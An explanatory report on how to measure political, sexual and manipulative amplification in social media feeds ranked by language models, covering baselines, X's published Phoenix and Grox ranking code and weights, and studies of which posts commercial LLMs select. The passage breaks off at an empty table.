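# Auditing political, sexual and manipulative amplification in social media feeds ranked by language models

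## What counts as amplification, and compared with what?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a person sees on a platform such as X, TikTok or Facebook. Twitter, which became X in 2023, at first gave every user a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In 2016 it began using machine learning to order the posts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) reports a very large experiment that took this change as its starting point. The big platforms now all use rankers, which are software that scores candidate posts and decides their order. Most rankers predict engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time.

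Companies have recently begun to build rankers from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, or from models with the same internal architecture. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, announced in October 2025 that the chatbot Grok would take over all ranking on X. People outside these companies want to know whether such rankers amplify political, sexual or manipulative posts, meaning that they give those posts extra exposure. Much of the public argument about amplification goes wrong at the first step because people don't specify what they are comparing that exposure with.

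The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, a 2021 US bill about liability for algorithms that amplify harmful misinformation, contained no technical definition of amplification. It did exempt feeds sorted chronologically or by overall popularity, which Lum and Lazovich (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, read as a hint of what the sponsors considered neutral. But whether a feed appears to amplify something, and by how much, can depend heavily on which of those two orders it is compared with.

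### What happens when someone opens the app

When a user opens the app, the platform first gathers candidate posts with a lightweight model or a set of rules, because scoring every post for every user would take far too much computing. The candidates include in-network posts, from accounts the user follows, and out-of-network posts, from accounts the user does not follow. The platform finds out-of-network posts through patterns in what users follow and like.

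The ranking model then gives each candidate a score. In April 2023, Twitter based this score on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The platform then filters the posts, though some platforms filter earlier or more than once. Moderation models estimate how abusive a post is, and the platform removes it or lowers its score. Hand-written rules stop one author from filling the screen or keep certain posts away from certain advertisements. Finally, the platform sorts the remaining posts and sends them to the phone.

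The person's response goes back into the system. A like becomes training data, and a new follow changes the in-network candidates for the next request. Lum and Lazovich conclude that "the algorithm" is the entire system, including search and the feature that suggests accounts to follow. A feed can hold too many partisan posts because the candidate step gathered too many, even if the scoring model doesn't favor them. An outsider who sees only the feed can't tell that case from a slanted scoring model.

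### The ratio, and one feed with three verdicts

Amplification is the extra exposure the ranker gives a kind of content compared with a stated baseline, which can be another feed or a pool of posts. The simplest measure divides the content's share of the ranked feed by its share of the baseline.

amplification ratio = (share of the ranked feed) ÷ (share of the baseline)

A ratio of 1 means no amplification, and a ratio below 1 means the content gets less exposure than in the baseline. Huszár and colleagues, who introduced the ratio, compared how many people posts reach with and without ranking. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, compare shares, as above, and report the result as a percentage change. On X in November 2024, they found that political posts made up 38.0% of their test accounts' chronological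 feeds and that this share was 14.2% higher in the ranked feeds, a ratio of 1.142. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feeds, and their share was 39.2% higher in the ranked feeds. Toxic posts had the higher ratio, but ranking added only one or two of them per hundred posts, compared with about five political posts. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying shares.

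*Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) argues that the shares should count impressions, the times a post appears on someone's screen, rather than likes or reposts. People have much more control over which posts they like than over which posts appear, so an auditor can learn more about the ranker from impressions.

Now take an invented case in which partisan posts make up 30% of the ranked feed.

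| Baseline | Partisan share of baseline | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 20% | 1.5 |
| Feed ranked by popularity alone | 28% | 1.07 |
| All posts on the platform | 10% | 3 |

A critic can say that a platform triples partisan content while the platform says it adds 7% to what popularity alone would deliver, and both figures can be calculated correctly because they use different baselines. Comparing the feed with a chronological one shows what the ranker adds to the user's own choice of accounts, while comparing it with a popularity ranking shows what the ranker adds to the preferences of users as a whole. Comparing it with all posts shows the gap between what people write and what people see. Stray and colleagues are surely right that no baseline is universally correct or neutral, but baselines fail in different ways, and an auditor can know which failure to expect.

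### How each baseline fails

Most audits use the chronological feed as their baseline because platforms have offered it as a real option and it holds constant whom the user follows. But the ranker also shapes the chronological feed, because it influences whom users choose to follow. Lum and Lazovich simulate 100 identical accounts and a ranker that boosts some of them for reasons unrelated to their posts. In each round, users have a 5% chance of following any account they see. After 50 rounds, the boosted accounts have gained so many followers that they crowd the chronological feed too. If the boost stays constant, the measured ratio then shows no amplification, however strong the boost is. Without the earlier bias, a strong boost would have produced a ratio of about 4. When the boost is made much weaker after the first 50 rounds, the ratio falls below 1, which makes the favoured accounts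 look disadvantaged.

Using a ranked feed can change the chronological feed it is compared with. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly moved some people from X's chronological feed to its ranked one for about seven weeks in 2023. By the end, these people had followed new accounts, and their chronological feeds held 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not been moved (about 24% compared with 15%, with a wide margin of error). A ranked feed with 30% conservative posts would therefore have an amplification ratio of 2 against the 15% baseline but 1.25 against the 24% baseline, even if the ranker had not changed.

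A platform can also change the feed that auditors use as a baseline. In November 2025, X began using Grok to rank its Following tab, which had been the chronological feed. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* quotes Musk's assurance that users can still choose the unfiltered chronological order, but Social Media Today reported that X had switched the ranking on for everybody in the latest version of the app. An auditor who records the Following tab without changing that setting compares one ranked feed with another.

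Out-of-network posts have no chronological baseline. A chronological feed contains only posts from followed accounts, so any other post has zero exposure there, whatever its content, and its amplification ratio can't be calculated. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025) put the out-of-network share of X's ranked feed at about half in 2024, up from 37% in 2023. One can still compare the two feeds as wholes, but the result then combines the effect of reordering posts with the effect of adding new ones, as Morosini and colleagues warn about their own figures. In the invented case, suppose that half of the ranked feed is in-network and 20% partisan, and the other half is out-of-network and 40% partisan. The ranked feed is then 30% partisan overall and the ratio is 1.5, but the whole increase comes from out-of-network posts, and the ranker has not favoured partisan posts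 from followed accounts.

Ye and colleagues created accounts on X that followed a politically balanced set of media outlets and both presidential candidates, and used those accounts' feeds as a substitute baseline for accounts that followed only one side. This comparison shows how much a partisan set of follows changes the recommendations, but it cannot show a tilt that applies to everybody. If X showed right-leaning commentators twice as often to all users, the doubling would affect both the partisan and the baseline feeds and cancel out of the ratio between them. They therefore also ran accounts that followed no one, to see what X recommends by default.

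The pool of candidate posts is a cleaner baseline when the auditor controls it. Pagan and colleagues drew 100 posts at random, asked a commercial language model for its top 10, and repeated this 100 times for each combination of model, platform and instruction. Because they knew that right-leaning authors made up 43.4% of their Twitter/X pool and left-leaning authors 17.9%, they could show that the models over-represented the left relative to the pool. They could not have shown this from the chosen posts alone. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) instead compares the chosen posts with the rejected ones. This makes gaps look slightly larger, because the pool includes the chosen posts. With 10 posts chosen out of 100, the gap between the chosen posts and the pool is nine tenths of the gap between the chosen and rejected posts.

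Outsiders don't see the candidate posts on a live platform, so an auditor has to compare the feed with a sample of all posts. That sample includes spam, half-finished conversations and posts in languages the user cannot read. The ratio of 3 in the invented case may be partly due to the ranker skipping posts nobody would want.

The clearest example of a popularity-only baseline comes from TikTok, which has hardly any follow-based feed to compare with. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, first compared what Republican and Democratic test accounts received, which assumes that the two parties' videos exist in equal proportion. To avoid that assumption, they then drew random samples in which a video's chance of selection depended on measures such as likes, comments and the size of its channel.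 These samples gave the skew that popularity alone would produce, and the observed skew was larger. (Nature published the work in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.) However, videos collect likes after the ranker has shown them to people, so popularity is partly a result of the ranking, and a ratio of 1.07 against this baseline may understate the ranker's effect.

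Asking users what they want gives the most direct baseline but takes the most work. It is needed because people don't want every post from the accounts they follow; someone may follow a friend for recipes but not want the friend's political posts. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten posts in the ranked feeds of 806 Twitter users and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. They asked the users whether they wanted to see posts like each one, then built a third feed from the posts they valued most. This feed had its own slant, with less anger and partisanship but possibly more content that agreed with the reader. It could also draw only on posts from the other two feeds.

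### Four claims, four kinds of evidence

News reports about biased feeds tend to conflate several claims that each need separate proof. The weakest claim is that the feed is skewed. To prove it, an auditor needs a fair record of what people saw, reliable labels for the posts and a stated baseline.

Saying that the ranker caused the skew is a stronger claim, because users and authors also shape feeds. Supporting it requires a comparison in which the ranker changes and behaviour does not. Stray and colleagues define amplification this way, as a difference between two algorithms "holding user behavior constant". Random assignment comes closest to this, and Huszár and colleagues had the largest case, with nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed. Even then, the result holds only for a period, because people adapt, which took three to six months in some experiments. Without random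 assignment, researchers must rule out rival explanations one at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that a hidden measure of engagement could explain the TikTok skew only if the parties differed on it 98 times as much as they differ in likes. Yasir Zaki, one of those researchers, told PsyPost for its article *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that TikTok's recommendations "treat Democrats and Republicans differently". His statement is about cause, but it is easy to mistake for a claim about motive.

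Evidence of motive comes from instructions, internal messages, testimony or a setting in the code that names a party or a person. Feed data cannot show motive, because if partisan posts draw more replies, a ranker trained to predict replies will favour them even if nobody intended it to. Morosini and colleagues note that such patterns often emerge from the training objective and cannot be found by reading source code. Intent can also be clear when it is doubtful that the amplification is algorithmic. *Lecture II* (2024), a philosophical lecture on how platforms distribute attention, discusses a chief executive who orders engineers to boost particular users, and doubts that this counts as *algorithmic* amplification. The order shows intent either way, and a memo recording it would be better evidence than any ratio calculated from feed data. Such written evidence may become more common with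 language models that take instructions in ordinary words, although Pagan and colleagues found a preference for polarised posts even when the instruction was simply to rank posts.

An audit has to measure people's views, not only count posts, to show that a feed changed them. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 4,965 people after randomly assigning their feeds. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved attitudes on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift. Party identification did not change, and switching the ranker off had no comparable effect.

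### What the auditor is counting

All these measurements depend on labels, and even political content, the easiest of the three kinds to label, is hard to define consistently. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a project that re-ranked real people's feeds, counted "civic" posts, meaning any about political or social issues. Morosini and colleagues required a clear reference to the US election, public policy, political institutions or actors, or an explicit partisan position. A post about loneliness among teenagers is civic under the first rule but probably not political under the second, so the two rules would give different shares of political content for the same feed. Partisan direction is even harder to label. On TikTok, "#trump" is among the hashtags that Democratic-aligned channels use most, so allegiance can't reliably be inferred from hashtags. Ibrahim and colleagues instead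 had language models classify video transcripts, but only 22.8% of the videos had transcripts, and they had to check that the rest looked similar.

Sexual content ranges from pornography and suggestive advertising to paintings and breastfeeding advice, with no agreed line between them, and much of the evidence is in pictures that a text classifier never receives. Manipulative content, loosely defined as posts that work by deceiving or pressuring people, may be even harder to label. The same sentence can come from a sincere believer or a paid network of fake accounts, so the label depends on facts outside the post. Tech Policy Press's *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* notes that measuring the amplification of a legal category such as "health misinformation" first requires someone to classify every item on the platform.

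Labelling errors can bias the amplification ratio even when the labeller makes them at the same rate in both feeds. In the invented case, partisan posts make up 30% of one feed and 20% of the other, a ratio of 1.5. If the labeller misses a fifth of them, the shares fall to 24% and 16% and the ratio stays at 1.5. If it instead wrongly flags a tenth of the non-partisan posts, the shares rise to 37% and 28% and the ratio falls to 1.32, which makes the ranker look more neutral than it is.

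For plainly harmful material, the ratio may be the wrong measure. If scams make up 2% of both the ranked feed and the chronological one, the ratio is 1, even though many people have seen scams. Lum and Lazovich suggest counting impressions of such content directly, with no baseline.

### Who does the auditing

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run their own accounts, called sock puppets, to record what the platform shows to a given type of user. In data donation, real users give researchers a record of what they were shown and did. In an independent experiment, researchers recruit real users and change their feeds at random, by paying them to switch settings or by re-ranking posts in their browsers. A platform can run a holdout, in which it keeps a randomly chosen group of users off a ranker, or off a change to it, and compares them with everyone else. Under the EU's Digital Services Act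 (DSA), vetted researchers, who are approved by a national regulator, can obtain non-public data from very large platforms. Where the ranker is a language model, an auditor can give a similar model a pool of posts and see which ones it picks.

An auditor is external if the platform neither employs them nor has a say in what they test and publish. This definition doesn't depend on how much access the auditor has. Morosini and colleagues observe that outside auditors typically get only black-box access, meaning they can vary what goes into the system and watch what comes out. Twitter's holdout study was internal because Twitter staff took part in it. A well-known study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which academics carried out in cooperation with Meta, falls somewhere in between. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation and had a smaller sample as a result. For most participants,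 they also had to rely on self-reports of having stayed on the assigned feed.

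## How do language models rank social media posts today?

A language model can do several different jobs in a feed, and public discussion tends to conflate them. In the code X published after Musk announced that Grok would take over ranking, the model that scores posts takes no written instructions. The announcement had suggested a chatbot that reads each post and decides who should see it. An auditor needs to know which arrangement a platform uses, because someone's judgement about what people should see can take the form of a number in one system and a written instruction in another.

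### Four designs

A language-model ranker is any ranker that uses a language model or a language model's architecture. Current systems follow four designs, and large platforms often combine them.

An engagement-trained transformer has the architecture of a language model but learns from long records of what people liked, watched or skipped. It learns to predict what a given person will do with a given post, whereas a chatbot learns to predict the next word of a text. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta deployed, with 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Meta calls it a generative recommender, but its ranking version scores items that the platform has already gathered, so this section includes it. Value judgements enter through the training data (which actions the platform records) and the action weights (how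 much each predicted action counts). For example, a large weight on replies favours posts that provoke them.

Some platforms start with a model already trained on ordinary text. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes how LinkedIn trained Meta's Llama 3 further to turn members and posts into lists of numbers, using only their text. LinkedIn can then fetch the posts whose numbers best match a member's. Associations that the model learned in its original training may therefore influence which posts become candidates for the feed.

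A labelling model labels posts as, for example, spam or adult content, and the ranker or its filters then use those labels. X's labelling service, Grox, works this way. The platform makes the judgements when it defines each label and decides what happens to posts that carry it. If "sexual" covers swimwear, posts showing swimwear lose exposure even though the ranker has no rule against swimwear.

A prompted ranker is a general language model told in ordinary words which posts to select or put first. In 2026, the social network Bluesky introduced an app of this kind, Attie, in which people describe the feed they want and Anthropic's model Claude helps build it. El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025) tested BONSAI, a research system with a similar aim, with 15 Bluesky users. BONSAI turns a person's description into a plan, gathers posts from suitable sources, then filters and orders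 them. The user can inspect and change each step. Participants found new material and got rid of irrelevant or toxic posts, but this took more effort than they were used to.

In these products, the model still decides which posts are outrageous when a user asks for "less outrage", even though letting users write the prompt seems the most democratic of the four arrangements. The preferences that Pagan and colleagues measured in commercial models could affect that decision. If a platform wrote the prompt itself, one sentence in it could skew every user's feed.

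A generative recommender outputs the identifiers of the next items to show, much as a chatbot outputs words. Engineers give each video a short code, with similar codes for similar videos, and train the model to continue a viewing history with the code of a suitable next video. YouTube's version, described in *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), starts from a pretrained language model and supplies candidates, which other models put in their final order. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, uses one model both to find videos and to choose among them, and generates a whole list at a time. A second model scores such lists, and the engineers train the first to prefer the high-scoring ones. Whoever defines that score decides during training what counts as a good list, so there may be no table of action weights for an outsider to request.

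X combines a transformer trained on engagement with a labelling model. Engadget reports that X is the only major social network to have published code for its recommendation system (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026), so it is the best case to examine in detail.

### How Phoenix scores a post

X ranks posts with a model called Phoenix. According to documentation X (2026) published in May, a store of recent posts named Thunder supplies the in-network candidates and a Phoenix search model supplies the out-of-network ones. One half of the search model turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, the other half does the same for every post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A Phoenix transformer then scores both groups together. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the repository, reports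 that the August code gathers a few thousand candidates per request, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35.

For each candidate, the transformer estimates how likely this particular viewer is to take each of a list of actions. The May documentation lists 15. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, sharing or lingering on the post, and the other four are marking it "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August code. A simple formula then combines them:

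score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)

X published working weights for user actions in August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 2 for an ordinary share, 4 for following the author, 5 each for replying, quoting and sending the post by direct message, and 20 for copying its link. The negative weights were −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for reporting.

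In this invented example, a calm post and a provocative post compete for a place in one person's feed, and only four actions matter.

| Action | Weight in August | Predicted probability, calm post | Predicted probability, provocative post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0.02% |

The calm post scores 0.050 + 0.025 − 0.043 = 0.032. The provocative one scores 0.020 + 0.150 − 0.086 − 0.047 = 0.037 and ranks higher, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it. By early December, X had raised the like weight to 0.708 and changed the "not interested" weight to −55.72. With only those two changes, the calm post scores 0.040 and the provocative one 0.020, which reverses their order. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, so a platform can change the slant of its feed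 without retraining the model.

According to Antipov's summary of X's explanation, the weights multiply the probability that this viewer will act, not the number of people who have acted. X added the explanation to the code soon after the August release, a day after people had divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly announced that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a small weight would leave it with no influence. X also says that a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the post reached the person in the home feed, which should weaken campaigns that send people a link to a post and ask them to report it. JOPR cautions that coordinated reports could still have an effect through the training data or the moderation systems.

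This arithmetic is not new, since the 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* shows. This contradicts Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, who told Engadget that the older system counted real likes and shares while the new one predicts them. The change is in the model that makes the predictions. The old system used hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are inputs that engineers devised one by one, according to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, whereas Phoenix learns from the sequence of a user's past actions.

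Phoenix also has an unusual restriction called candidate isolation. A transformer normally lets the elements of its input influence one another. Phoenix lets each candidate draw on the viewer's history but blocks any influence between candidates, so a post about an election gets the same score whether the batch holds fifty other election posts or none. A prompted ranker that receives a hundred posts in one prompt may score a post differently depending on the others. X says it isolates candidates to make scores consistent and reusable. JOPR found that the system stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes and can build a refreshed feed from them without running Phoenix again.

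After each post is scored in isolation, several later steps compare posts. According to JOPR, a second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. Out-of-network posts keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from followed accounts, so these posts must score a third higher than an original post from a followed account to rank equally. If two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. Another step moves one little-seen post from a small account up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place, and another spreads similar posts apart.

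People at X still choose the numbers that turn its transformer's predictions into a feed, although the company writes in its documentation, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That description may be fair for the transformer's inputs.

### Why Phoenix is not the Grok chatbot

X adapted the architecture of Phoenix's transformer from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released openly. Phoenix represents posts as lists of numbers, which it looks up with hash functions (a way of turning an identifier into a position in a table), and it returns probabilities of user actions. It does not follow written instructions about which posts to favour, and the published scoring path has no place for an engineer to enter one, such as "prefer friendly posts". Asking the Grok chatbot which of two posts it prefers therefore reveals very little about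 how Phoenix would score them.

Musk has said that the feed has been "purely AI" since November 2025, a remark that Social Media Today reported in January. That is compatible with the published code if "AI" means a trained model, but not if it means a chatbot exercising editorial judgement. (X's use of Grok to sort the Following tab is a separate matter.)

### What Grox does

X's Grox service uses a language model to read posts. According to dicemanorama (2026), an online guide to the May code, Grox runs new posts through a version of Grok that handles both images and text, and classifies them by topic and for spam and safety violations. Grox also produces numerical summaries of posts for other parts of the system.

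A separate visibility system then uses labels from Grox and other sources to allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. Antipov found labels for sexual content, graphic violence, insults, incitement to hatred, impersonation and breaches of "civic integrity", among others. A civic integrity label can confine a post to its author's own page. Some sexual content stays visible to the author's followers but isn't recommended to other users, and JOPR counts 26 checks that apply only if the viewer doesn't follow the author. A sexual or political post can therefore lose nearly all its out-of-network exposure, whatever score Phoenix gives it.

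Onyx Digital's *Excluded to reduce gameability* traces how the service assigns one label, for coordinated spam. It gives a language model a set of replies and asks which look coordinated. Ordinary code then discards the answer if the newest reply is not among the flagged ones, if the thread's author has already replied to that account, or if the model has flagged only one post. These fixed rules limit the damage from a single odd judgement. But the repository does not include the instructions that tell the model what coordinated spam looks like. According to a comment in the code, X left them out to make the system harder to game.

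In November 2026, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, a mild form of manipulation. These labels show how a labelling model can affect a post's score. According to X's description in the code, predicted replies do not count when a post carries the reply label, so the provocative post in the invented example would lose its 0.150 and fall below zero. By early December the system was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidates, but the public code did not include the final switch, so an outsider could not confirm that the penalty was in use.

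### What X published, and when

Twitter first published its ranking code in 2023, including the weights, under which one reply counted as much as 27 reposts. Social Media Today says the company never updated that code, although the Knight Institute noticed one early revision of the weights. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised new code within seven days and further releases every four weeks.

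The first release, on 20 January, showed the structure of the pipeline and the form of the score. X withheld the weights "for security reasons" and did not include the trained model or its training data. "We have the code to run the algorithm", Lazzaroni told Engadget, but not the model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said nobody could really use it for auditing.

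The next major release took sixteen weeks, not four. On 15 May, X added the Grox code, the system for placing advertisements, and a small pretrained version of Phoenix that anybody could run. This version has two transformer layers and comes in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. Outsiders can use it to watch the parts work together, but without the full model, no one can tell whether the two have the same biases. The May documentation still gave the formula without its numbers.

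The release of 13 August was 10 to 15 times the size of the earlier codebase, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. It contained the weights, much of the filtering code, the code that trains Phoenix, and synthetic data for trying it out. In *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes X as saying that people should be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that unnamed researchers had seen the code beforehand. X also began testing a tool that gives users a monthly summary of the labels on their account and posts.

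*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the August code, reports that the full model's trained parameters and search indexes were absent, as were the Grox prompts, some rule files and the code that builds a user's action history. X had also replaced several severity cutoffs, which decide how bad a post must be before a rule applies, with the dummy value 9.99. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run the ranker themselves. They can, but if they train it on synthetic data, its rankings will reflect the behavior of invented users.

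Updates became more frequent after August. SpaceXAI, which hosts the code, lists one on its repository page for 10 September, and others followed through the autumn. The weight for "not interested" changed four times in under four months, from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The weights for muting, blocking and reporting did not change.

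Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight would leave the order unchanged. The raw numbers are therefore misleading. The weight on "not interested" grew by 29% from August to December, but the like weight grew by 42%, so "not interested" fell from 86 times a like to 79 times. Copying a link fell from 40 times a like to 28 times. Anyone who quotes a weight should give its date, and probably the ratio too.

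X also changed the step that boosts posts with few views. In August, it applied to posts from accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. By December, the limit was 50,000, and X was offering these posts only to people who read the language they were written in.

### Has the bias moved out of sight?

A week after the January release, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg argued in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the new code is less transparent than it seems. Earlier versions openly singled out Musk's posts and distinguished Republican from Democratic ones. In the new version, Wiedemann says, the trained model itself favors right-wing extremist content and conspiracy theories. It has learned to treat posts with many likes, replies and reposts as interesting, and populist and right-wing actors get a disproportionate share of those reactions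 through emotional and insulting posts. Wiedemann concludes that Musk no longer needs to tell programmers to write a political slant into the code.

Since August, X's published code has shown how much a predicted reply counts in ranking a post, which nobody outside X could tell in January. The code also shows decisions about politics, including a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations. If X raised the reply weight in the published file to favour provocation, readers would see the change.

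But the main criticism still holds. The weights set how much a predicted reply counts, while the predictions themselves come from the trained model. If Phoenix overestimates how often people reply to one party's posts, those posts will rise in the feed even though every published weight looks neutral. With the missing parameters, outsiders could run tests, for instance by giving the model matched posts from both parties and comparing its predictions with what users actually did. Reading the parameters would not settle the question, since Thickstun doubts that even X's own engineers understand what happens inside such networks. The training data would help show where an error came from, and Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that it was among the things he most wanted to see.

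No release has tested Wiedemann's account of which way the model leans. It is plausible, and the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues found more conservative content in X's ranked feed, but that was in 2023, before Phoenix. Posts that make people angry collect replies, but they also collect mutes, blocks and reports, which count against a post much more heavily than replies count for it. Whether these posts gain or lose reach overall has to be measured. The comparison with earlier code also needs care, because a line of code that records how Republican posts are doing does not by itself boost them.

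All of this assumes that X runs the code it publishes. Several commenters on Slashdot doubted that it does, and outsiders can't confirm it from the repository alone. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system matches it. That check would be more useful than another release of files if it covered the trained model and the hidden switches as well as the code. Without it, outsiders have to compare the published rules with the feeds people receive.

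## Which posts do language models favour when asked to choose?

Anyone can audit a prompted ranker without starting from the feed, by giving the underlying model a batch of posts, asking it to choose some, and comparing its choices with the batch. These queries reveal little about X's Phoenix, but they are relevant to products such as Attie and to any platform that writes its own ranking prompt.

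The most detailed evidence comes from two studies by the same four researchers, one from April 2026 and one from November.

### Six prompts and 54,000 picks

In the April study, Pagan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. They used six prompts. One was just "Rank these posts." The others asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, generate engagement, inform people or provoke debate. The models saw the text of each post, cut off at 200 characters, but no author names or like counts. Across 5,400 queries, the models picked 54,000 posts. The study's headline figure of 540,000 selections is the number of posts they were shown.

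The study's simplest measure is the average score of the picked posts minus the average score of the pool. On a polarization score from 0 to 1, the picks exceeded the pool by 0.231 with the debate prompt, 0.208 with the bare "Rank these posts", 0.157 with the engagement prompt and 0.149 with the informative one. The abstract reports that every configuration amplified polarization, but in a few cases the picks scored lower than the pool with the general-audience and viral prompts.

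The bare prompt came second, which seems odd. Pagan and colleagues conclude that models have default preferences that appear without guidance. The wording of the prompts suggests a more specific reason. All six ended by telling the model to rank the posts "from most to least relevant", but the bare prompt gave no audience or purpose by which to judge relevance. A news item is easier to rate as relevant than a stranger's remark about lunch. A platform that gives no guidance therefore still influences which topics its users see. On Twitter/X, the bare prompt raised the share of posts about news and social concerns by 35 percentage points and cut the share about daily life by 24. When the prompt mentioned a general audience, the news share fell by 4 points.

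A more serious problem is that the polarization score is probably a topic classifier's confidence that a post is about news or social concerns. The study attributes the score to the classifier described in *Twitter Topic Classification* (Antypas, Ushio and colleagues, 2022), which sorts tweets into 19 topics, none of which is polarization. The three pools had average "polarization" scores of 0.45, 0.80 and 0.82, and the share of posts about news and social concerns was 45%, 78% and 82%. On Twitter/X, the debate prompt raised the score by 0.412 and the news share by 41.8 points. *Twitter Topic Classification* includes a sample tweet with this label that reports Apple's removal of apps from its Chinese store, which is hardly polarizing. The November study used the same classifier only for topics and had no polarization score.

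The April study gives good evidence that these models favour posts about news and social issues, but it doesn't establish whether they favour the more divisive posts on those subjects.

The toxicity result doesn't have this problem, because the researchers measured toxicity with a separate classifier. The pools averaged about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the engagement prompt, Claude's picks averaged 0.138 higher, which roughly doubled the toxicity. With the informative prompt, they averaged 0.103 lower, which removed most of it. Gemini's picks shifted almost as much (+0.120 and −0.101), and GPT-4o Mini's shifted less (+0.028 and −0.055). The models had no data on what people had liked or shared, so Pagan and colleagues suggest that the models learned in training to associate mildly toxic language with engagement. Claude's toxicity bias averages −0.014 over all six prompts, so an audit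 that reported only this average would miss both effects.

Prompts with nearly the same meaning gave different results. On Twitter/X, asking for the "most popular/viral" posts lowered the share of news by 9 points, while asking for those with the "most engagement" raised it by 28.

### The politics of the authors

In the April study, left-leaning authors' share of the picks on Twitter/X was 9.0 percentage points above their share of the pool, while right-leaning authors' share was 4.2 points below. These differences also varied with the prompt. Left-leaning authors gained 16.7 points with the debate prompt and 14.4 with the bare prompt, but had no gain with the viral prompt. Right-leaning authors gained 3.6 points with the engagement prompt.

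However, the researchers inferred these authors' politics without asking them. They gave two small language models each author's profile and some posts, and accepted a label only if both models agreed. They did this for 279 authors, and 37% of the pool got no label. The method is somewhat circular, since the associations that lead one model to call an author left-wing may also lead another to pick that author's posts. With so few authors, a handful of prolific ones could also shift the result.

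*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, the November study, removes most of these doubts. It uses 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter/X users who had answered a YouGov survey about their politics, age, gender, race, income and four other characteristics. The researchers kept the six prompts and replaced Gemini 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also varied what the models knew, in five levels:

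- the text of the post alone
- the text with facts about the account, such as its number of followers
- the text with the post's date, likes and reposts
- the text with both the account facts and the post's record
- all of this plus the author's survey answers.

Every condition used the same 100 pools of 100 posts, so a difference between two levels can't come from a different set of posts.

When given only the text of posts, the models favoured both ends of the political spectrum over the middle. Left-leaning authors' share of the picked posts was 3.8 percentage points higher than their share of the rejected posts, and right-leaning authors' share was 2.6 points higher. Centrists' share was 4.9 points lower and the centre-right's was 2.4 points lower. The table converts both studies' results into amplification ratios, with the pool as the baseline. For the November study, this assumes that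 every author contributed equally to the pool, and the centre-left figure is calculated from the other four.

| Study | Authors | Share of pool | Share of picks | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
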